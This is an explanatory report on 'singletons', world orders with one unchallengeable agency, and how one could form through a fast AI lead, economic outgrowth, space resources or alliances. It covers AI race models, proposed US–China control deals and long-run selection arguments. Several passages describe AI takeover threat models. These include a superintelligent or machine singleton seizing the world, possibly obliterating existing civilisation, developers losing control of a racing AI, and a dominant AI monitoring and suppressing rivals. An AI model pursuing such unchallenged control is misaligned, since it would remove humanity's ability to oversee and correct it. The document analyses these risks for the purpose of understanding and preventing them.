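# The singleton in long-run AI futures: the value of unchallenged control and the cost of keeping it

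## What is a singleton?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, powerful enough that nobody inside or outside its territory can displace it. The agency might be a world government, a superintelligent machine or a set of rules that everyone enforces on everyone else. No singleton has existed. The idea comes from the study of humanity's long-run future, where philosophers, economists and political scientists argue over what unchallenged control would be worth and how much its holder should sacrifice to keep it.

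### Bostrom's definition

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) uses the term for a world order with a single agency at the top that has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Many governments have been able to tax people and draw boundaries, but none has had a guarantee against overthrow.

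Bostrom uses "agency" very broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine whose existence or plans no other entity could threaten. It could also be an "upload" (a human mind copied into a computer) that became superintelligent and took over the world. His odder examples have no ruler. For instance, if all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to accept the same basic values, then those values, together with everyone who held them, would be an agency in his sense.

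A self-enforcing moral code might tell its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. While the followers are few, an outsider loses little by staying out. Once they are many, and can check who complies and punish those who do not, outsiders lose much more. Even agents with no sympathy for the code then have a selfish reason to adopt it, so it can spread to everyone. Bostrom adds that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society, so a universal ban on theft would presumably not be enough.

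On Bostrom's account, these arrangements all share the ability to solve global coordination problems such as arms races, where everyone would gain if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he makes this ability part of the definition. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises the book's definition of a singleton as a single global agency strong enough to solve all the major coordination problems. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has a looser definition, under which humanity forms a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent.

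A world council might settle every arms race and still fall to a coup by its own guards. Such a council would meet the 2014 definition but not the 2005 one. The 2005 definition is more useful for questions about rebellion because it includes security against overthrow.

### How much a singleton has to control

A singleton could, like a liberal democracy, contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own ends, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does. Bostrom imagines a machine singleton that people would hardly notice in daily life, because it would enforce a few background conditions such as basic security and otherwise leave them alone. It might even increase diversity if that served its goals. He warns against picturing every singleton as a large human bureaucracy, rigid and prone to expanding its own powers, though some would be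 like that. According to LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on a forum about rationality and AI, diverse forms of organisation could exist inside a singleton, but only within strict bounds.

Readers of Katja Grace's summary debated how much work it would take to hold those bounds. SteveG pointed out that a dominant AI could hardly stop every other AI from existing. Small systems could survive in a niche or escape at close to the speed of light, and removing them from all the matter they might inhabit would be very complicated. Sebastian Hagen replied that this was unnecessary. The dominant AI could leave other intelligent entities alone, monitor them, and interfere only if one grew too powerful. If Hagen is right, an AI can stay dominant by limiting everyone else's power, which is much less work than eliminating them.

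Another commenter, diegocaleiro, wanted to go further and count any agency that could hold back evolutionary selection pressures as a singleton, even if it could do nothing else. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that such a limited agency would matter much and was not sure what the proposal would mean. The proposal also fits poorly with the 2005 definition, because an agency that could steer evolution but could not stop an army would lack the first of Bostrom's two powers.

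### Hegemons, colonies and multipolar worlds

A hegemon in the ordinary sense is a state much stronger than any other. It is not a singleton if rivals can resist it or catch up. The United States between 1945 and 1949 is the standard example. It alone had nuclear weapons, and it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear technology. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin recognised that the American side could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. The United States also did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union by force. In 1949 the Soviets tested their own bomb, which ended the American monopoly.

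Some writers use these words more loosely. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), applies "global hegemon" to a single dominant military power (which could be a company), a dominant coalition or a global government. Only some of these would be singletons. In military studies, Zweibelson (2023) warns of a catastrophic war between those who have a functioning AI singleton and those who are trying to develop one. By Bostrom's definition, a side that could lose that war does not yet have a singleton.

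Controlling the whole Earth is not sufficient either. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach of Earth, since it could suppress every rebellion at home and still lose a war to one of them. It could also stop being a singleton without anything changing on Earth, if a colony it had founded became strong enough to refuse its orders. Bostrom allows, however, that many singletons could coexist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

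International relations scholars call the world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more than two centres of power. "Multipolar" sometimes covers everything that is not unipolar, as the EA Forum (2021) notes in its entry on polarity. In writing about AI, the word can simply mean that no single AI or agent takes over the world, as in LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*. In this report, a multipolar world has several independent powers at the top, none able to dominate the rest. A world with a hegemon falls between a multipolar world and a singleton, because it has one leading power that cannot fully suppress its weaker rivals.

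### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls this an open question but thinks it is more likely true than not.

He first notes that people have organised themselves at ever higher levels, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, and more recently into regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continues, it ends with one organisation at the top. New technology could help this along, since better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence would make a large domain easier to hold together. A singleton could also form more abruptly, if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing that positions individual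 molecules) and then stopped everyone else from catching up. People might come to want a singleton too, if the problems that only it could solve became more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

Bostrom also names forces that work against the formation of a singleton. Cryptography may make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control, especially as more of life and the economy moves online. If the drawbacks and risks of creating a singleton outweigh the benefits, people may see this and resist.

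The historical trend seems the weakest of his reasons. Many empires in the same record broke up, and a trend towards larger units could level off at a few great powers. The argument from a technological lead does not depend on the trend, so a reader who rejects the extrapolation can still find the hypothesis plausible. The hypothesis is also easier to accept because the singleton could form at any time and last for any length of time. This also means that no number of multipolar centuries would refute it. In the 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill considers a nearer period and finds it reasonably likely that a global hegemon, in his broad sense, will arise in the decades after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

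### The vocabulary of control

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The holder may decline to use it, so having one does not guarantee a singleton. It is also hard to tell who has one. In the discussion under Katja Grace's summary, Joshua Fox suggested that the American nuclear monopoly may have been such an advantage. Another commenter, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Grace writes that copies of one AI program might together outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive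 strategic advantage, if different parties controlled different copies.

Any singleton with a large domain needs subagents, which are agents it creates or employs to act for it, such as officials, AI copies, or the government of a distant colony. Distance alone can make them necessary, because signals cannot travel faster than light and a colony many light years away cannot wait for instructions. A subagent that can act alone can also disobey. A rebellion is an attempt by any agent inside the domain, whether a subagent or an ordinary subject, to escape the singleton's control or replace the singleton. An attack by a civilisation the singleton never ruled is an external threat.

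Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or which values they rule by, is very likely to persist for an extremely long time. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill explains that the term is awkward because it suggests a condition nobody can escape, but in a central case the people in power could change course at any time and never do. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which lock-in happens when uncertainty about how some feature will turn out in the long run drops sharply.

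A singleton can exist without lock-in. The overview *what is lock in* reports a definition by Riedel in which, if there is an AGI singleton and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in. A democratic world republic whose citizens revised their values every generation would meet the first condition but not the second. Lock-in can also occur without a singleton. MacAskill describes two countries that bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely by building all their military and police AIs to obey it.

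### Three points of view

To say that control is valuable, one has to say for whom.

Control is valuable to a singleton to the extent that it helps the singleton achieve its goals, whether those goals are good or terrible. A machine that wanted to cover the planet in solar panels and a republic that wanted to end poverty would both have reason to avoid overthrow, because neither could count on its successor to continue the work.

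The people a singleton governs might value it for keeping the peace but resent it for what it forbids. LessWrong's entry lists strong stability as a benefit, and restrictions on personal freedom and the loss of any choice between ruling systems as drawbacks. It also notes that a singleton does not have to support a civilisation at all, and might obliterate the existing one on coming to power.

An impartial view counts everyone's interests equally, including those of people not yet born and of beings outside the singleton's domain. Its conclusions can differ from those of both the ruler and the ruled. If a world dictatorship falls, the dictator's goals suffer and the subjects are glad, but the revolt may still be a disaster from an impartial view if the war of succession leaves the planet uninhabitable. Similarly, a population might be content under a regime that does great harm to others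 elsewhere.

In some of Bostrom's examples, the first two standpoints are nearly the same. If the singleton consists of everyone's shared values, the rulers are also the ruled. The two standpoints differ most under a dictatorship or a machine with goals that no human shares. In those cases, an argument that control is valuable to the singleton gives nobody else a reason to want that control to last.

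### Can a singleton lose control?

Bostrom's definition makes this subject hard to discuss, because no rebellion can succeed against an agency that can prevent every threat to its supremacy.

Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) argues from physics that no agency could have such a power. An inevitable threat is one that eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, although the agency may be able to delay it. A universal inevitable threat eliminates every possible agency in this way. The heat death of the universe is a likely candidate, since an agency presumably has to process information, which is impossible at maximum entropy. Other candidates are the exhaustion of some essential resource and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy vacuum expands at the speed of light and could destroy every agency it reaches. If any of these threats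 is real, no agency can prevent all threats to itself, so there can be no singletons in the literal sense.

The objection holds if the definition is read literally, but a small change answers it: "any threats" can be taken to mean threats from other agents. Technically Exists observes that a universal inevitable threat can never come from an agency, because the agency could have acted otherwise, and the threat would then not have been inevitable for it. All such threats are therefore natural. Heat death, for example, would end a singleton without putting another agent in its place.

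A successful rebellion can leave it unclear whether the government it overthrew was ever a singleton. Suppose a world government looks unassailable for a thousand years and then falls to its own colonial governors. Perhaps it never fully qualified, because it had a weakness from the start that nobody had exploited. Or perhaps it did qualify and later lost its power, because its surveillance decayed or the governors developed a weapon that the capital could not match. The government itself might be unable to tell which was true until the revolt came. Bostrom leaves room for a singleton to lose its power. He writes that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if security technologies become good enough to stop internal challenges from emerging, a remark that would be pointless if the definition already required permanence. This report therefore counts an agency as a singleton if it meets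 the definition at a given time, whether or not it will keep its power.

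## How could one agent gain unchallenged control, and what does competing for it do?

A singleton could form if one power conquered the rest, if one country grew until its rivals no longer mattered, or if the strongest powers agreed to merge. Most of the routes that writers have worked out in any detail involve advanced AI, and most of those give rivals a reason to hurry.

### A fast lead in AI

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a route to unchallenged control that starts with an AI that can do AI research. It helps build a better AI, which does the research faster still. The leader's prospects depend on how long its lead is compared with how long this feedback loop takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the transition took a few weeks, a project with a six-month lead would finish before any rival had begun. If it took ten years, the same lead would mean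 little, because rivals would pass each milestone soon after the leader.

The leader would still have to turn superintelligence into power over other states. Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for this in *The Manhattan Trap*. The leader's military capability has to jump suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise. Superintelligence also has to enable the leader to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still destroy the leader's cities does not have to submit.

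Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, puts China well behind the United States in both computing power and the ability to find new algorithms. Even a much smaller gap could be decisive if the feedback loop were fast enough, because a lead of a few months could become enormous before anyone closed it.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers what happens to national economies once AI and robots can do all the work. Today, economies grow roughly exponentially, and two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if a country can use its output to add labour by making more chips and robots, that labour produces more output, and the growth rate rises as the economy gets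 bigger.

Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. If one economy starts twice as large as another, then by the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by only about 80%, and the larger is eleven times its size. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

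The equation treats each country as a closed economy. If countries trade, the larger trading bloc grows faster, and a country that wants to outgrow everyone else combined has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass one half after developing AGI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (That figure makes sense if the ratio of American to foreign output rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3.)

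No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover how the Dutch company ASML makes chip-manufacturing machines. Davidson replies that if losing trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. In an economy that doubled every year or faster, the leader would also recover quickly.

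Davidson is more worried about copying. A country behind the frontier can adopt technologies that the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. To prevent this, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from selling profitable products abroad. It would also have to give up much of the value of its AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. If American AI systems taught German workers to build robots in German factories, those robots would be in Germany, and so would the robots they went on to build. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. A small group that had taken over the government might make that effort, and so might a bloc of allies determined to outgrow authoritarian states.

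A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disputes this, arguing that people leak secrets and spy at human speed, so if one country progressed at 100 times the normal pace, leaks to its rivals would not speed up a hundredfold. This is convincing about espionage but less so about trade, since AI systems that taught foreign workers would spread technology at closer to AI speed. People can also own factories abroad and keep much of the profit, as European colonisers did with the railways and plantations they built.

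Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, describe the same split more generally. On one view, rivals can always imitate and invest, so early leads in AGI erode, and the only uncertainty is how fast. On the other, AGI may let a leader entrench its position permanently, which no earlier general-purpose technology did. The researchers note that the debate often rests on competing intuitions.

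### Taking the Sun's energy first

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. A Dyson swarm, a large collection of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, could capture some of the rest. A swarm that intercepted 0.1% of the Sun's output would receive about 3.8 × 10²³ watts, which is roughly two million times the sunlight that falls on Earth and about 20 billion times the power humanity now uses.

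In a three-stage model from the debate on space governance, actors first compete for control of Earth, through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody wins, they compete for the energy of the Sun, and if nobody wins that, for the galaxy. The model's author guesses that the first stage will determine about 70% of the long-term future and the second about 30%, leaving almost nothing for the third. These numbers, like the ones that follow, are rough personal estimates.

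The second stage favours whoever starts first because the swarm's collectors power asteroid mining, which supplies the material for more collectors. One construction plan takes 31 years to gather its material, and 99% of the mining happens in the last four. After four years of this feedback loop, the first mover has about 80 times its original collector area. A rival starting then would need about 80 times the first mover's initial investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the first mover spent $500 million. Even with the money, the rival might be unable to build and launch that much hardware. The first mover could also put its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

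Critics answered that rivals would not wait, because a delay of even one year could be decisive. Anyone who could build a swarm with self-replicating machines could use similar machines to expand industry on Earth, and every capable power would already be racing to do so. The model's author replied that a country fighting for survival might have nothing to spare for space, and that a weaker state might gamble on a huge investment there. A first mover might also pass off its early work as ordinary asteroid mining, though the author was only about 20% confident that this could work even for a short time. Another critic thought secrecy was impossible, since most of the technology does not exist and developing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo.

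The critics seem to have the stronger argument. The 80-fold figure measures the disadvantage of starting four years late, but it is not evidence that anyone would start that late. Davidson's essay on growth raises a related doubt. Space could make a country dominant only if one with, say, 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources. Otherwise, space would only let an already dominant country secure its position.

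### Agreement and permanent alliance

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so an alliance could meet Davidson's condition for outgrowing the rest of the world before any single country did. But it would have trouble staying together. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

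Davidson suggests that a shared ideology could hold such an alliance together, or that members could use AI to make promises they could not break. Such promises would bring the alliance close to being a singleton, since it could not split, and it would have no rivals if no outsider could catch up. It would be voluntary only for its members, since the people it outgrew would have had no say.

A worldwide agreement could leave fewer people out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes an example treaty under which states would hold off superintelligence until they could develop it safely. Such a treaty would not by itself create a singleton, because members could withdraw or cheat and it would govern only one technology. It might become one if enforcement could stop every member from breaking the rules and control over AI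 brought control over everything else.

### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

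A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

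If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins. It keeps just enough safety that the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. With a gap of Δ between the two, that level is Δ/e (or full safety, if Δ is larger than e). At maximum enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.2 would therefore accept an 80% chance of disaster. When µ is 1, the formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

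| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The inputs are arbitrary, so the percentages are not forecasts, but in the model less enmity always lowers the risk, and ignorance of capabilities is always at least as safe as knowledge of them. More teams usually raise the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is fairly high. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a large group of teams probably includes a strong one.

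The value of e depends partly on what is at stake. It is low for a company that expects to lose some sales to a rival, and close to 1 for a state that expects the winner to rule it forever. The belief that the prize is unchallenged control therefore makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and encouraging teams to merge, but each merger also brings the world closer to having only one independent power.

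### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that superintelligence would give its owners complete dominance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for lasting military superiority. The reasoning was that if someone was going to have such power, it should not be an authoritarian state.

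Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. They argue that such a state should not want to race to build it.

If a superintelligent AI could disarm all of its developer's rivals, they would have good reason to attack the project before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres. If they could steal the research instead, the leader would lose its lead. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals did not grasp what was at stake, but then they would not be racing and it would have no need to race either. Hiding the project would be difficult because it would need enormous data centres. Rivals might also hold off because they thought they could win, but then they would have to be close behind, and the leader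 would have no time to spare for safety.

A project that escaped attack might still lose control of its AI. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves researchers little time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of a machine that can defeat any army would be terrible. Even if the system stayed under control, its few operators would be in a position to dominate their own country, so seeking such an advantage is a poor way to defend democracy.

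Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is greater than 1/9. With these payoffs, inspectors would not have to be very reliable to make an agreement work.

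However, this result depends heavily on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint. If it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A government that was confident it could control its AI and survive any attack might well see the situation that way. The argument is therefore much more persuasive to someone who accepts that winning is very dangerous than to someone who doubts it.

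Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing makes sense. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States abstains, and that Chinese dominance would be as bad as a loss of control. Building is then the less risky choice. An agreement would change this only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

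Safety can also be a reason to seek a lead. In the race model with full information, the winner's safety is Δ/e, so the further ahead a team is, the more careful it can be without losing the race. A lead that comes from greater skill or well-kept secrets might therefore make a disaster less likely. But skipping precautions is always an option for a team that wants a lead, even when it cannot become more skilful. Rivals may also respond to its lead by skipping their own precautions.

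### Deterring or preventing a sprint

Under a deterrence proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that sought dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. To keep sabotage from leading to a wider war, states would build data centres far from cities, let others see what was happening inside them and tell each other in advance how they would escalate. They would also track advanced chips to keep them away from terrorists. The proposal uses the threat of attack, which Katzke and Futerman count as a danger of racing, to deter states from racing. This works only if states notice a bid for dominance in time and agree on what counts as one.

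*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, relies on a deal between the United States and China. Its six authors, who include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, want to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that countries would forbid rapid bursts of AI-driven AI research, publish almost everything about how they train advanced models, and let companies elsewhere catch up. They would also keep new computing power easy to destroy, so that nobody could use it to race if the deal broke down.

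*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, describes the inspections. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them all into data centres that each side could audit. The planners estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Both countries would raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause when AI roughly matched the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

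The deal would also block the economic route to dominance. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. In the scenario, countries therefore cap their growth at one doubling a year.

Publishing research is supposed to weaken the motive for racing. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, argues that companies now hurry to find better algorithms because secret algorithms are their main advantage over competitors. If everyone could see a discovery at once, a company would gain little by adopting a method that made its AI more capable but harder to monitor. In the race model, by contrast, knowing more about rivals tends to raise the risk, but teams there learn how far ahead their rivals are without learning how to catch up, and no regulator limits them. If the deal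 collapsed, though, several nearly equal competitors would know each other's abilities, which is a very dangerous position in the model.

Davidson's essay on "dry tinder" makes a similar point about computing power. In the scenario, the stock of computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while limits on software hold AI back. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, a burst that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day, and whoever started it might win before anyone else could react.

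To prevent this, the plan would have each power put its data centres where the other could destroy them. American ones might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought's essay questions whether either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in return, along with the factories and robots that made up most of its economy. It would also fall further behind, because in the scenario the United States has less than twice China's computing power in 2040 but ten times as much as China in the protected reserves that would survive. This also makes an American threat more believable than a Chinese one.

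Davidson leans towards limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, which would leave less computing power available for a sudden race. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects and that the resulting AI systems might be harder to understand. Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up. If the deal then failed and China won, the likely result would be a single global dictator. Davidson is still broadly sympathetic to the plan and thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance.

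Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that Plan A has detailed arrangements for watching and destroying computers but almost none for deciding what to allow. If two governments disagreed about whether a new system was safe, they would have no way to settle it except the threat of destruction. The planners themselves put the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

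The scenario ends with governments giving AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other ways people could wreck the peace. This happens once researchers are certain that the systems are safe, perhaps around 2040. Humans still decide ordinary policy. If the systems acted together and nobody could overrule them, a plan meant to stop anyone from pulling ahead would have produced something much like the unobtrusive machine singleton that Bostrom imagined.

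## Why is unchallenged control thought so valuable?

A government might seek unchallenged control because it fears what a rival would do with it. A more general argument for wanting a singleton applies even if every rival is decent. An agent with rivals has to use its resources to keep up with them. If it diverts resources to anything else, such as art or its citizens' comfort, it falls behind and may eventually lose the resources it meant to enjoy. Only an agent without rivals can stop competing without this risk.

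### What a singleton could prevent

In his 2005 note, Bostrom lists coordination problems that a world of many independent powers might be unable to solve. Arms races are expensive even when they never lead to war, and with future weapons they could end in extinction. A state or elite might also gain a decisive lead and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. If people had created a singleton beforehand, it could have shared the benefits more fairly.

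The list also includes a race to colonise space, and evolution towards forms of life that nobody would value. These are the most distinctive reasons for wanting a singleton. States have sometimes limited an arms race by treaty while keeping their independence, but nobody has yet had to regulate settlers light years away or minds that can copy themselves. Both dangers can arise without war or malice, simply because many agents make slightly different choices and some of those choices spread faster than others.

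### Burning the cosmic commons

The cosmic commons is the unowned matter and energy of space, open to whoever arrives first. The economist Robin Hanson modelled a race for it in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the model, space is almost empty apart from "oases" such as stars. A "seed" lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which launches more seeds.

Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it, because it would be hard to enforce property rights against seeds flying at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists want different things, or their values mutate, and each colony can act on its own preferences. Technology has stopped improving, and colonization has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

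Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and on average one in A survives the journey. The colony then founds an average of G = N/A new colonies. If its seeds travel a distance x, and the time from one landing to the next is T, its descendants advance at a speed of x/T.

If colonists at the front regularly had G = 2, their numbers would double every generation. Some could launch a little earlier or fly a little further, accept fewer survivors, and pull ahead of the rest, so that their descendants became the new frontier. This would continue until there was no growth left to trade for speed. Colonists at a stable frontier therefore move at the highest speed that still allows G = 1. If a colony launches a million seeds, on average one founds a new colony and the rest perish.

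This outcome can happen even if nobody wants it. A colony that spends its resources on cities or music may do very well, but it launches fewer or slower seeds, so the descendants of other colonies reach the next empty star first.

Frontier colonists would also spend far more on each seed to gain a small advantage. If the risk of destruction is constant over each light year, the average number of seeds needed for one to survive, A, grows exponentially with distance, and halving the risk reduces A to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then worth no more than a million seeds that can travel twice as far, or a thousand that can travel four times as far. A colony with the resources for a trillion ordinary seeds would be willing to spend up to a million times as much on each seed to double its range.

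Most colonists eventually fall behind the frontier. If they keep the values of their frontier ancestors, they hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks. The colonists use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore resources that take too long to become useful, which might include most starlight.

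The model was partly meant to explain why astronomers see no aliens. If such a wave of colonisation had already passed Earth, there could be a lone untouched system like ours in a large quiet region full of unused resources. There should also be abandoned mines and launchers, a shortage of whatever supports fast growth, and a "wall" of active colonisation at some distance. Hanson acknowledges that seeing no aliens would be just as unsurprising if civilisations like ours almost never arise, so it is not much evidence for the model.

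A singleton could prevent the race, but only if it formed early enough. In a later book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson argues that the crucial period begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the home economy is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and better-equipped forces after anyone who leaves without permission. Once its growth slows, reprisals become much harder. In a mailing-list exchange about the original paper, Hanson (1998) estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who had slipped ahead of the wave would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. A singleton that formed after they left might therefore control everything except the frontier.

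In the chapter, Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### Evolution towards worthless forms of life

Selection could have similar effects without anyone leaving Earth. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that we should not assume evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, will keep producing better forms of life. Its past success proves little, because even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, all observers would be on the remaining 0.1% and would see a record of progress.

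In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploaded people can buy parts of their thinking from specialists. An upload might rent a module to do arithmetic, another to put thoughts into words, and eventually one to make personal decisions. Uploads who preferred to think for themselves would be less efficient, and competitors would gradually displace them. The result could be an immensely rich society, with structures more intricate than anything that exists today, in which nothing was conscious. Bostrom is troubled that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since a conscious machine could matter just as much.

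In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive, high-intensity work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Friendship, games, humour and art disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

People still enjoy all these things after billions of years of evolution, but this is weak evidence against either scenario because humans are not well adapted to their present environment. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could find, and very few men do. People also reproduce slowly, so the economy has outgrown the population and incomes have risen. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly and double their numbers in days, faster than any economy could grow. Without limits on copying, their incomes would fall until they could barely afford to make another copy.

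Play and art might survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can maintain. Bostrom doubts this too, because an auditor could inspect a digital mind directly and certify its abilities using far fewer resources. Some extravagant displays also aren't worth having, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, where rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

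The argument still depends heavily on an uncertain assumption. Perhaps the parts of a mind have to fit each other so closely that a complete, human-like mind is the most efficient unit. Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think either that these scenarios are the default or that they are not.

### A small difference in growth

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep their consciousness and their interest in things worth doing for their own sake. Suppose eudaemonic agents own 99% of the world's wealth, and the other 1% belongs to agents who have given up both and whose wealth grows one percentage point a year faster. With continuous growth, the ratio of eudaemonic to other wealth after t years is 99e^(−0.01t). The two groups have equal wealth after about 460 years, and after 1,000 years the eudaemonic share has fallen to about 0.45%.

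The eudaemonic group may still have grown much richer. If the growth rates were 2% and 3%, its wealth would have multiplied about 485 million times. Bostrom distinguishes agents who lose what they have and die out from agents who survive with an ever smaller share. He considers even the milder outcome a disaster, because most of the world's resources would go to uses that nobody values.

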